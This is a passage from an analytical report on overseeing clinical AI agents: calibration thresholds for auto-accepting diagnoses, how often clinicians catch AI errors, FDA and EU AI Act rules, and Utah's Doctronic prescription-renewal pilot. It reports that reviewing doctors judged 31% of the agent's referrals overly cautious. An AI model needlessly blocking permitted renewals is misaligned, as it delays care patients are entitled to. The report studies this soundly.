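A score of 0.65 means little by itself, so each hospital has to find out which scores go with correct diagnoses among its own patients. It runs the agent on 120 to 300 past cases with known diagnoses and uses the median score as the threshold, which stays fixed once the agent is in use. Qiu and colleagues chose the median in advance because hospitals that search for the threshold that accepts the most cases tend to fit it to chance features of the sample, and the threshold then performs substantially worse on new patients.

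The hospital next checks what share of the accepted diagnoses were right. The target is 95%, but a small sample can reach 95% by luck. The protocol therefore requires the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound to reach 95%. This bound is roughly the lowest true accuracy that is still plausible given the sample. An agent that makes no errors needs at least 52 accepted cases to pass. With 60 accepted cases, a single error lowers the bound to 92.9% and the agent fails. With 150, it can make up to three errors and still pass.

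If the agent passes on a single consultation, the hospital accepts its diagnoses for new cases that score above the threshold and sends the other cases to a doctor. If it fails, the hospital tests the five-run version, in which software groups matching diagnoses and takes one from the largest group. A case goes to a doctor if no two runs produce matching diagnoses or if the overall agreement is too low. If this version also fails, doctors review every case. The five-run version suits cases where the history and results are already on file. For a patient waiting in a clinic, the researchers recommend skipping it and going straight to a doctor.

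Only the known diagnoses in the calibration set provide outside validation. The model that scores the evidence also made the diagnosis, so it has the same gaps in medical knowledge as the agent, and it scores only the evidence that the agent collected.

### Where automatic acceptance was justified

To evaluate the protocol, the researchers randomly split each group of patients 200 times, each time calibrating on one part and testing on the rest.

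| Patients | Cases | Correct overall | Correct in the accepted half, one run | What the protocol decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% | One run was enough in 98% of splits |
| Four causes of acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% | One run failed in 82.5% of splits, and five runs nearly always passed |
| Cases from nine groups of specialties | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% | Doctors review everything, in every split |
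| Liver cancer, full records | 181 | 92.3% | 98.9% | Doctors review everything in 72% of splits |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 181 | 86.2% | 94.5% | Doctors review everything in 98.5% of splits |
| Liver cancer, no imaging reports | 181 | 79.0% | 84.6% | Doctors review everything, in every split |

Repeating the consultation helped in abdominal pain cases because the agent's mistakes were partly random, as with the gallbladder patient. The protocol met the 95% target on new patients in 96% of the 200 splits. It wrongly approved the agent in 3.5% of splits.

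Repeated runs did not make the diagnoses in the mixed specialty cases reliable enough to accept automatically. In one case, a patient had tuberculosis of the central nervous system. Three of the five runs found a positive tuberculosis test in the spinal fluid, but each gave a different wrong diagnosis. The other two never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke. Larger models did better but still fell well short of the target. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest model tested, 86.1% of the accepted half were right, and the protocol did not allow automatic acceptance even with the target lowered to 90%.

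The full liver records look safe at 98.9% accuracy, but the calibration sample had only 60 accepted cases, so one error was enough to fail. This strictness seems justified. A simple search for cancer terms in the radiologists' reports was as accurate overall as the agent, which suggests that the agent was largely repeating the radiologists' conclusions. When the researchers added patients to make the rarer of the two cancers much more common, accuracy in the accepted half dropped to 88.3%. A threshold that is safe for one mix of patients can therefore become unsafe when the mix changes, and an individual patient's score would not reveal the problem.

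The threshold also passes the diagnoses of about half the patients, however poor the evidence is. Without any imaging reports, it still selected a "best" half, and 15% of those diagnoses were wrong, but the calibration test stopped them from being accepted.

The study used only past records, and in the three larger groups the same small model simulated both the patient and the doctor. The study assessed only the final diagnosis, although the agent also used its prescribing tool during the consultation in 93% of the main group's cases. A real hospital would have to hold these prescriptions until the diagnosis had passed, or the doctor's review would come too late.

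### How many errors survive the review

In the main group, the agent diagnosed 463 of the 551 patients correctly and 88 wrongly. Accepting the top half would have let 3 errors through and sent the other 85 to clinicians. Qiu and colleagues describe these 85 as intercepted, but no clinician took part in the study, so nobody knows how many a clinician would have corrected. The table gives averages for three possibilities.

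| Share of the 85 errors that reviewers catch | Errors they miss | Total errors left, with the 3 accepted | Share of all 551 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5 | 45.5 | 8.3% |
| 70% | 25.5 | 28.5 | 5.2% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 11.5 | 2.1% |

Even excellent reviewers would miss more errors than the automatic half lets through, because they would have to catch over 96% of the 85 errors in their pile to match it. Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the cases humans check, so improving the reviewers would do far more good than tightening the threshold. The table also leaves out any errors that reviewers might introduce into the roughly 190 correct diagnoses they review.

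Selective review still compares well with reviewing everything. If doctors reviewed all 551 cases and caught 70% of the errors, about 26 errors would remain, compared with 28.5 under selective review. The hospital would be doing twice as much reviewing to prevent two or three more errors. If the lighter load raised the doctors' catch rate from 70% to 73%, selective review would be safer than reviewing everything.

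### How well clinicians catch wrong advice

The best recent evidence suggests that 50% may be optimistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

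When a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct diagnosis in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). That rate excludes cases where both were initially wrong. The published counts imply 44 of these, none of which ended with the physician giving the right answer. Overall, the final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, about a third. If clinicians caught a third of the 85 errors in the main group, almost 60 of the 551 patients would keep a wrong diagnosis.

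Physicians who thought that no passage supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad passages at random, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result is a warning about the common practice of adding citations so that doctors can check an AI's answer, because a passage about the right disease can look like proof without supporting the answer.

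Older experiments found similar or worse results. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, radiologists of every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions also lowered clinicians' accuracy, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

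Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where they read slides with and without an AI's prediction. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers concluded that it had led the pathologist into the same error in only 12 of them. Pathologists may therefore have caught as many as 90% of the AI's errors, though the true figure is probably lower because they would have misread some of those slides without the AI. Access to the original image can't explain the contrast with the mammograms, because those radiologists had it too. Part of the explanation may be how difficult the AI's answers were to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify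 independently.

A randomised trial in ordinary practice also offers some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes how a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments. This is only weak evidence that they would have noticed a mistake.

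If reviewers reliably caught an AI's errors without adding their own, a doctor with an AI should do better than the AI alone, but often this hasn't happened. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI by itself. In the dermatology experiment, physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had accepted all of CORA's answers, five percentage points more than they did. An AI that is better on average can still make mistakes that a doctor would easily catch, so these results don't justify removing the doctor. But they do mean that a hospital has to measure whether review adds safety rather than assume it does.

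### Alert fatigue and the design of the review

Evidence on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, mostly predates AI agents. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were sensible because the warning didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who has learned to dismiss irrelevant warnings is likely to dismiss an important one too. Qiu and colleagues cite this work to support selective review but did not test for fatigue themselves.

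One benefit of the protocol is that doctors should find errors in a larger share of the cases they review. Almost one in three of the diagnoses it sends them is wrong, compared with about one in six in the main group as a whole. Whether this keeps doctors alert after the two-hundredth case is an open question.

Qiu and colleagues also recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis and reasoning from the doctor by default, so that a wrong answer can't sway the review. The doctor sees only the evidence and a warning that the case is unreliable. However, the doctor must then make a second diagnosis, which takes longer than approving the first, and the study didn't count doctors' time. A compromise is to reveal the agent's diagnosis after the doctor has recorded one. The dermatology experiment suggests that this only partly protects doctors from being swayed, because those physicians had all committed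 to an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

A hospital can test its reviewers by mixing in past cases that the agent is known to have misdiagnosed and counting how many they catch. Agreement rates, such as those from Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions by AI, can't replace this test, because a doctor who approves everything always agrees with the AI. The hospital also needs to check a sample of the automatically accepted cases to see whether the error rate has risen. Such measurements are uncommon in research. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and concluded that researchers assess clinicians' oversight less consistently than accuracy.

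### The reviewer in American law

In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a health professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

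The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance from 29 January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by identifying the information the software uses, describing in plain language how the software works and how they tested it, and flagging missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, and that this bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

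The guidance is also more permissive about single recommendations. The law firm Hooper Lundy points out that software previously had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This could cover an agent that advises on the feverish surgical patient, as long as a doctor has time to consider the advice. Software that raises an alarm when it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is still a device.

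Qiu and colleagues' agent would almost certainly be a device too. No professional reviews the half of diagnoses that it accepts automatically, and many of the conditions in its main group are emergencies. The exemption fits the older arrangement, in which a doctor makes the decision with advice from software.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on whether the software is intended to allow independent review, not on evidence that doctors carry one out, although the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. CORA showed physicians the passages behind its answers, much as the guidance encourages, and those passages seem to have contributed to physicians accepting some wrong answers.

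### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

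Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore comply while accepting some diagnoses automatically, but the developer would have to justify this.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that lawmakers rejected a proposal to take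 medical devices out of the Act's high-risk rules. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that systems already on the market have a grace period. Under the Act, they are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on developers' quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Developers therefore have no official standard for showing that human oversight works, and no set share of errors that reviewers must catch.

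## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah has begun testing an AI agent that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A doctor at first approves everything the agent decides, then steps back in stages. The agent, which belongs to the New York company Doctronic, went live in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

Renewals are a cautious place to start, because a human has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it for months. But the patient may have changed since then, and a renewal can give them another 90 days of tablets.

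### What the state waived

The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends some rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. A sandbox lets a state gather evidence before it changes its laws, though in this pilot the evidence comes from real patients. Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 to make sandbox agreements in any industry. Arizona and Texas also had AI sandboxes by January 2026, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

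The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft". Utah normally treats prescribing without a licence as unlawful. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule for 12 months when Doctronic's agent renews a prescription within the agreed limits. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

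The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on one of these renewals. Doctors needed this protection because prescriptions will still carry a Doctronic physician's name after the agent starts deciding alone, as Drug Topics (2026) reports. The company must tell pharmacists when a renewal came from an AI.

Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue all stay in force. Doctronic's terms of service were at odds with the right to sue, because they said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 a policy memorandum from the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) proposed removing the first clause and no longer applying the cap to renewals. A pharmacy expert had told Drug Topics in April that Doctronic acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable,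 and the company says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out how to treat a claim, mostly because they haven't been asked to.

### How a renewal works

The agreement lists 192 products that the agent may renew. Some are low-risk, such as vitamin E and melatonin. Others are contraceptives, antidepressants, blood thinners, and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. The list originally included a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself disturb the heart's rhythm. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids, injected drugs, and short courses of antibiotics. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to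 see a clinician.

A patient first opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the name, the drug and the dose. The agent queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

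The agent then interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and it asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and, if it decides to renew, sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy. One of the founders told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

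The identity check and the Surescripts query provide outside validation, but almost everything else depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention. A Surescripts query can show that a doctor doubled the dose, for example, but it wouldn't show that the patient has since started passing blood.

The agent must escalate a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information, or suggests the drug is doing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. The automatic triggers depend on the agent's ability to recognise a complicated case, which is a known weakness of such systems. Utah wrote more concrete triggers for Legion Health, a company whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of AI Policy, that agent must hand over any patient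 who shows signs of suicidality or mania, has severe side effects, or is pregnant.

Escalating a request disrupts the patient's care much less than refusing it, because a doctor takes over. As long as a doctor is available before the tablets run out, caution is a safer default here than in the hospital case where blocking an antibiotic could leave an infection untreated.

### Withdrawing the doctor in three phases

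Under the agreement, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent issues renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review only 5–10% of renewals each month, again after they are issued. There is also a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

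Press accounts describe review rules that the signed agreement does not support. Fortune reports that doctors will review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10% of later ones. The drug list has nine classes, so if those are the categories, doctors would approve 2,250 renewals before the agent acted alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would mean checking about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals instead of all of them. State officials can amend the agreement in writing, but in April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) still described a second phase in which clinicians review renewals soon after the agent issues them.

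In the latest public report on the pilot's phase, published seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare said it was in Phase 1, with a doctor approving every renewal. Doctronic expected in July to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The original 12 months ended in late October, and the state may grant one extension of up to a year. There has been no public sign of an extension or a second phase.

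Utah has used the same staged design for other companies. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's agent, which began operating in September 2026, issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| Agent | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews everything afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of 192 products | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
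| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Weekly |

Legion also has to meet a numerical standard. Doctors must agree with its agent in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with its AI, but sets no figure it must reach. The state has said only that Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving on. Without a set figure, officials have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, which makes it easier to justify a lenient decision.

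The protection lost in Phase 2 depends on the drug. If a doctor finds a mistaken renewal a week later, they can call the patient and cancel the rest of the supply, but the patient has already taken a week of tablets. That will rarely matter with a cholesterol drug, but a week of a blood thinner could kill a patient with an undiagnosed stomach ulcer. The agreement puts both kinds of drug on the same timetable and sets no deadline for the Phase 2 review.

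### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the pilot's first five months, which the state published in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

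At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew. A first doctor would approve about 655 of these, a second doctor would approve another 43, and neither would approve the remaining 22 on the information available. The agent would refer the other 280 requests, and doctors would consider about 87 of those referrals unnecessary. Across all 1,000 requests, the first doctor would agree with the agent about 85% of the time.

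Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard Utah set for Legion. The two pilots may count disagreements differently, and a request for more information is milder than a refusal. Still, it is odd that the agent with the longer and more varied drug list has the looser standard.

The second review also favours the agent. It covered only cases where the first doctor hesitated, so it could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Second doctors would presumably have questioned some of the 655 approvals if they had reviewed a sample of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reasonably points out that doctors sometimes disagree, and says they agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. A fair comparison would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently, not just a second review of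 disputed ones.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been conscientious, but the company needs high agreement to reach the phase in which it saves money on their time. The state has since begun an independent review, and Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that it was bringing in outside evaluators. The sample was also small. If it had 100 recommendations, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%.

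The reviewers judged the information the agent had gathered, and this more basic problem would remain even with a large sample and independent doctors. If the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the agent and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success. Automation bias can raise agreement further. The agreement rate is therefore some evidence of how the agent interprets a file, but very little evidence of whether the file is complete, and it does not measure what happened to the patient afterwards. To check whether the file is complete, a doctor would have to interview a sample of the patients again without seeing the agent's notes, or compare those notes with the medical record.

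Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That would spare some patients a wait for a doctor. But an agent that approves more harmless renewals will probably approve more harmful ones too, and the Phase 1 results come from the agent before any such change. If Doctronic loosens the agent between phases, it would be fair to run the new version on the stored Phase 1 cases and have doctors approve its decisions again for a while.

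### What a clean safety record can prove

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its doctors and its agent above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

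Suppose that the pilot gets through all 250 patients in Phase 1 without a serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 250 patients, this gives about 1.2%, or one serious harm for every 84 patients. For the 1,250 patients in the first two phases combined, it gives 0.24%, or one in 417. The last column below shows how easily an agent that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 could get through each trial unnoticed.

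| Patients with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A rate of 0.24% would be serious for such a routine service, since it would mean serious harm to 240 out of every 100,000 patients. The true rate may well be far lower, or even below the rate when busy doctors approve renewals in bulk, but 1,250 patients are too few to establish that.

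The calculation also makes several assumptions that favour Doctronic. It counts every patient, although the agent recommends renewal for only about 72% of requests. If each of the first 250 patients made one request, about 180 would get a recommendation to renew, and the limit would rise from 1.2% to about 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm, but Doctronic has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds two months later may tell the hospital but not Doctronic. Finally, it treats the 192 products as equally risky. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly, there would be between six and seven per product. Even if ten patients took a blood thinner and none had a serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 26%. The press version of the plan, with 250 renewals for each category, would have been much better in this respect.

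The most important assumption concerns the doctors, who in Phase 1 can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A clean record in that phase therefore reflects the work of both the agent and the doctors. If the doctors catch half of the dangerous renewals, no harm in 250 patients is compatible with an agent that would seriously harm 2.4% of patients on its own, or about 12% if they catch 90%. The better the doctors are at catching dangerous renewals, the less a clean record shows about what will happen without them. For deciding on Phase 2, it would be more useful to know how many renewals the doctors stopped because the patient would have been in danger. The state reports something close to this, the 3% that neither doctor approved, but in those cases the doctors wanted more information and did not necessarily expect harm.

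Phase 3 will be slow to detect a rare problem. If the agent issued 1,000 renewals a month and 0.24% of them were dangerous, there would be two or three dangerous renewals a month, and a 5% sample would include one about every eight months. A sample weighted towards blood thinners, and towards older people who take many drugs, would find dangerous renewals sooner than a random one. Checking hospital admissions among all the agent's patients would be better still, since it could pick up harms that no one had traced to a renewal.

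### Whether the agent should see the full record

Doctronic's agent has the patient's answers and the Surescripts data, but the original agreement doesn't require it to see the medical record. The Utah Office of AI Policy asked in its May memorandum whether the agent should. A record can show that a patient's kidneys have weakened, which matters for the diabetes drug metformin, or that a tablet now lowers their blood pressure too much. It may also contain a diagnosis that the patient left out, such as bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant, or a letter from a hospital that stopped a drug the pharmacy data still shows as an active prescription.

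The office countered that many renewals already happen without the record. Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and in ordinary clinics a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription, and an online renewal service could plausibly reduce that share.

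The office itself saw the weakness in the comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Changes over time also matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have. An emergency refill in Utah covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, until the patient reaches a prescriber, while Doctronic's service takes the prescriber's place.

The office considered three options. Option A would have let the agent renew a prescription only after it had retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient had agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Option B requires the company to recommend one of these steps and to record the reason if the patient declines. Option C would have changed nothing. The office chose Option B, mainly because it thought the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a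 record matters most, and because doctors review everything in Phase 1.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. The memorandum's examples of useful test results include kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests, yet metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine are all on the list. Phase 1 is temporary, and its doctors mostly see what the agent collected. The office also worried that Option A would exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah's adults by one estimate. But those people could have taken the free appointment, so Option A would have excluded only people who refused it or couldn't attend. It would also have been somewhat less convenient and taken a good deal of clinicians' time.

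For the riskiest drugs, the office proposed stricter rules than Option B. It wanted the heart-rhythm drug flecainide removed from the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding, possible strokes, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients on these blood thinners would also get only 30 days of tablets at first, see a doctor at around day 90, and need current laboratory results on file before Doctronic could release the drug. Similar rules would cover steroids and one diuretic.

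This makes more sense than a single rule for all 192 products, because the information matters much more for some than for others. A record will almost never change the decision to renew an allergy tablet, but a recent kidney test could easily change the dose of a blood thinner. The same reasoning supports a hard requirement for metformin and levothyroxine, at least when the patient can't say when they last had a blood test.

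Reading the record also puts the patient's privacy at risk. The office hardly considered this, mentioning privacy only as a reason why a patient might decline. A full record can contain a pregnancy, a psychiatric history, or a doctor's suspicion that the patient sells their pills. Doctronic has to log every decision point for later review, so details the agent reads may end up in the logs.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has a "minimum necessary" rule that requires healthcare providers, and companies that handle data for them, to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the information that a purpose requires. Where the rule applies, they need a specific justification to use or request an entire medical record. The rule doesn't apply when someone discloses information to a healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for treatment. For example,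 a family doctor can send a specialist a patient's whole chart without first deciding which pages matter.

Renewing a prescription is treatment, so if Doctronic or its physicians make the request as a healthcare provider, the exception probably allows a hospital to send everything. It is less clear whether the agent may then read everything. The exception covers disclosures and requests but not a provider's internal use of what it receives, so the provider still has to limit access to what each role needs. The rule refers to people in the workforce, such as nurses and billing clerks, and doesn't specify how to treat software that reads charts by itself. The natural reading is that an agent that renews metformin should have only the access it needs for that task.

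Doctronic has promised more than the exception requires. Its safety plan, which is part of the agreement, commits the agent to processing only "the minimum necessary health information" for a safe decision. The agreement also bars the company from selling users' data or using it for advertising, even after removing names.

One way to keep the promise is to put ordinary software between the record and the agent. For metformin, the software could release only the latest kidney results, current medicines and relevant diagnoses. But the crucial fact may be in a free-text letter, such as the one from the hospital that stopped the drug. A separate program could search letters for the drug's name and pass on only the relevant sentences, or send the case to a doctor when it finds any. Either would expose much less than the full chart, but someone would have to test how often the search misses something.

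### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and it said professionals with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand. It also argued that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and new interactions, so renewals are not a routine administrative task. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

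Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their condition has changed. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania complained that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The company's main evidence was its own study of 500 telehealth consultations, which compared the agent's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of doctors. The diagnoses matched in 81% of cases, but renewing a prescription is a different context of use from diagnosing a patient.

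The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. It wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and a physician was approving every renewal. The department reminded the board of its advisory role and invited it to review the data and future proposals.

This is a fairly strong defence of Phase 1. A doctor who approves a renewal from the agent's notes may well have more information than one who clears a queue of requests at the end of the day. But the board objected to renewing prescriptions without a doctor's assessment, and the state's answer relies on a safeguard that the plan removes after 250 patients.

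The objections had some effect. Utah and the board set up a joint working group, and the state's slides list changes to the pilot that include better access to records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. Perrone reports that several drugs came off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In July, the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. But the state has recruited clinicians to assess proposals through the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*.

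Those clinicians will be busy, since the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Mello thinks most of the drugs on Doctronic's list are low-risk, but she warns of scope creep, in which approval for one narrow use of AI quickly leads to much wider ones. Nolla's pilot is an early example. Utah allowed an agent to write first prescriptions, though only for mild acne, before the state had published any results from an agent renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

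### The federal question

A state sandbox can't waive federal law. States license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, but Doctronic's agent doesn't clearly fall under either authority. The company regards its service as the practice of medicine, which the state would regulate. Some experts told Perrone that the service falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach under the current administration.

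Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same problem about Nolla's agent with ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether the agent is a medical device, whether it needed the FDA's review before the pilot began, and whether only a licensed human can prescribe. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug. Utah has agreed not to punish unlicensed prescribing by Doctronic's agent, but it has not licensed the agent. A Doctronic doctor's name on the prescription may satisfy the federal requirement while that doctor still approves each renewal, but that is much harder to argue once the agent makes the decision and the doctor supplies only a name.

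## Heart-failure agents checked by rules outside the model

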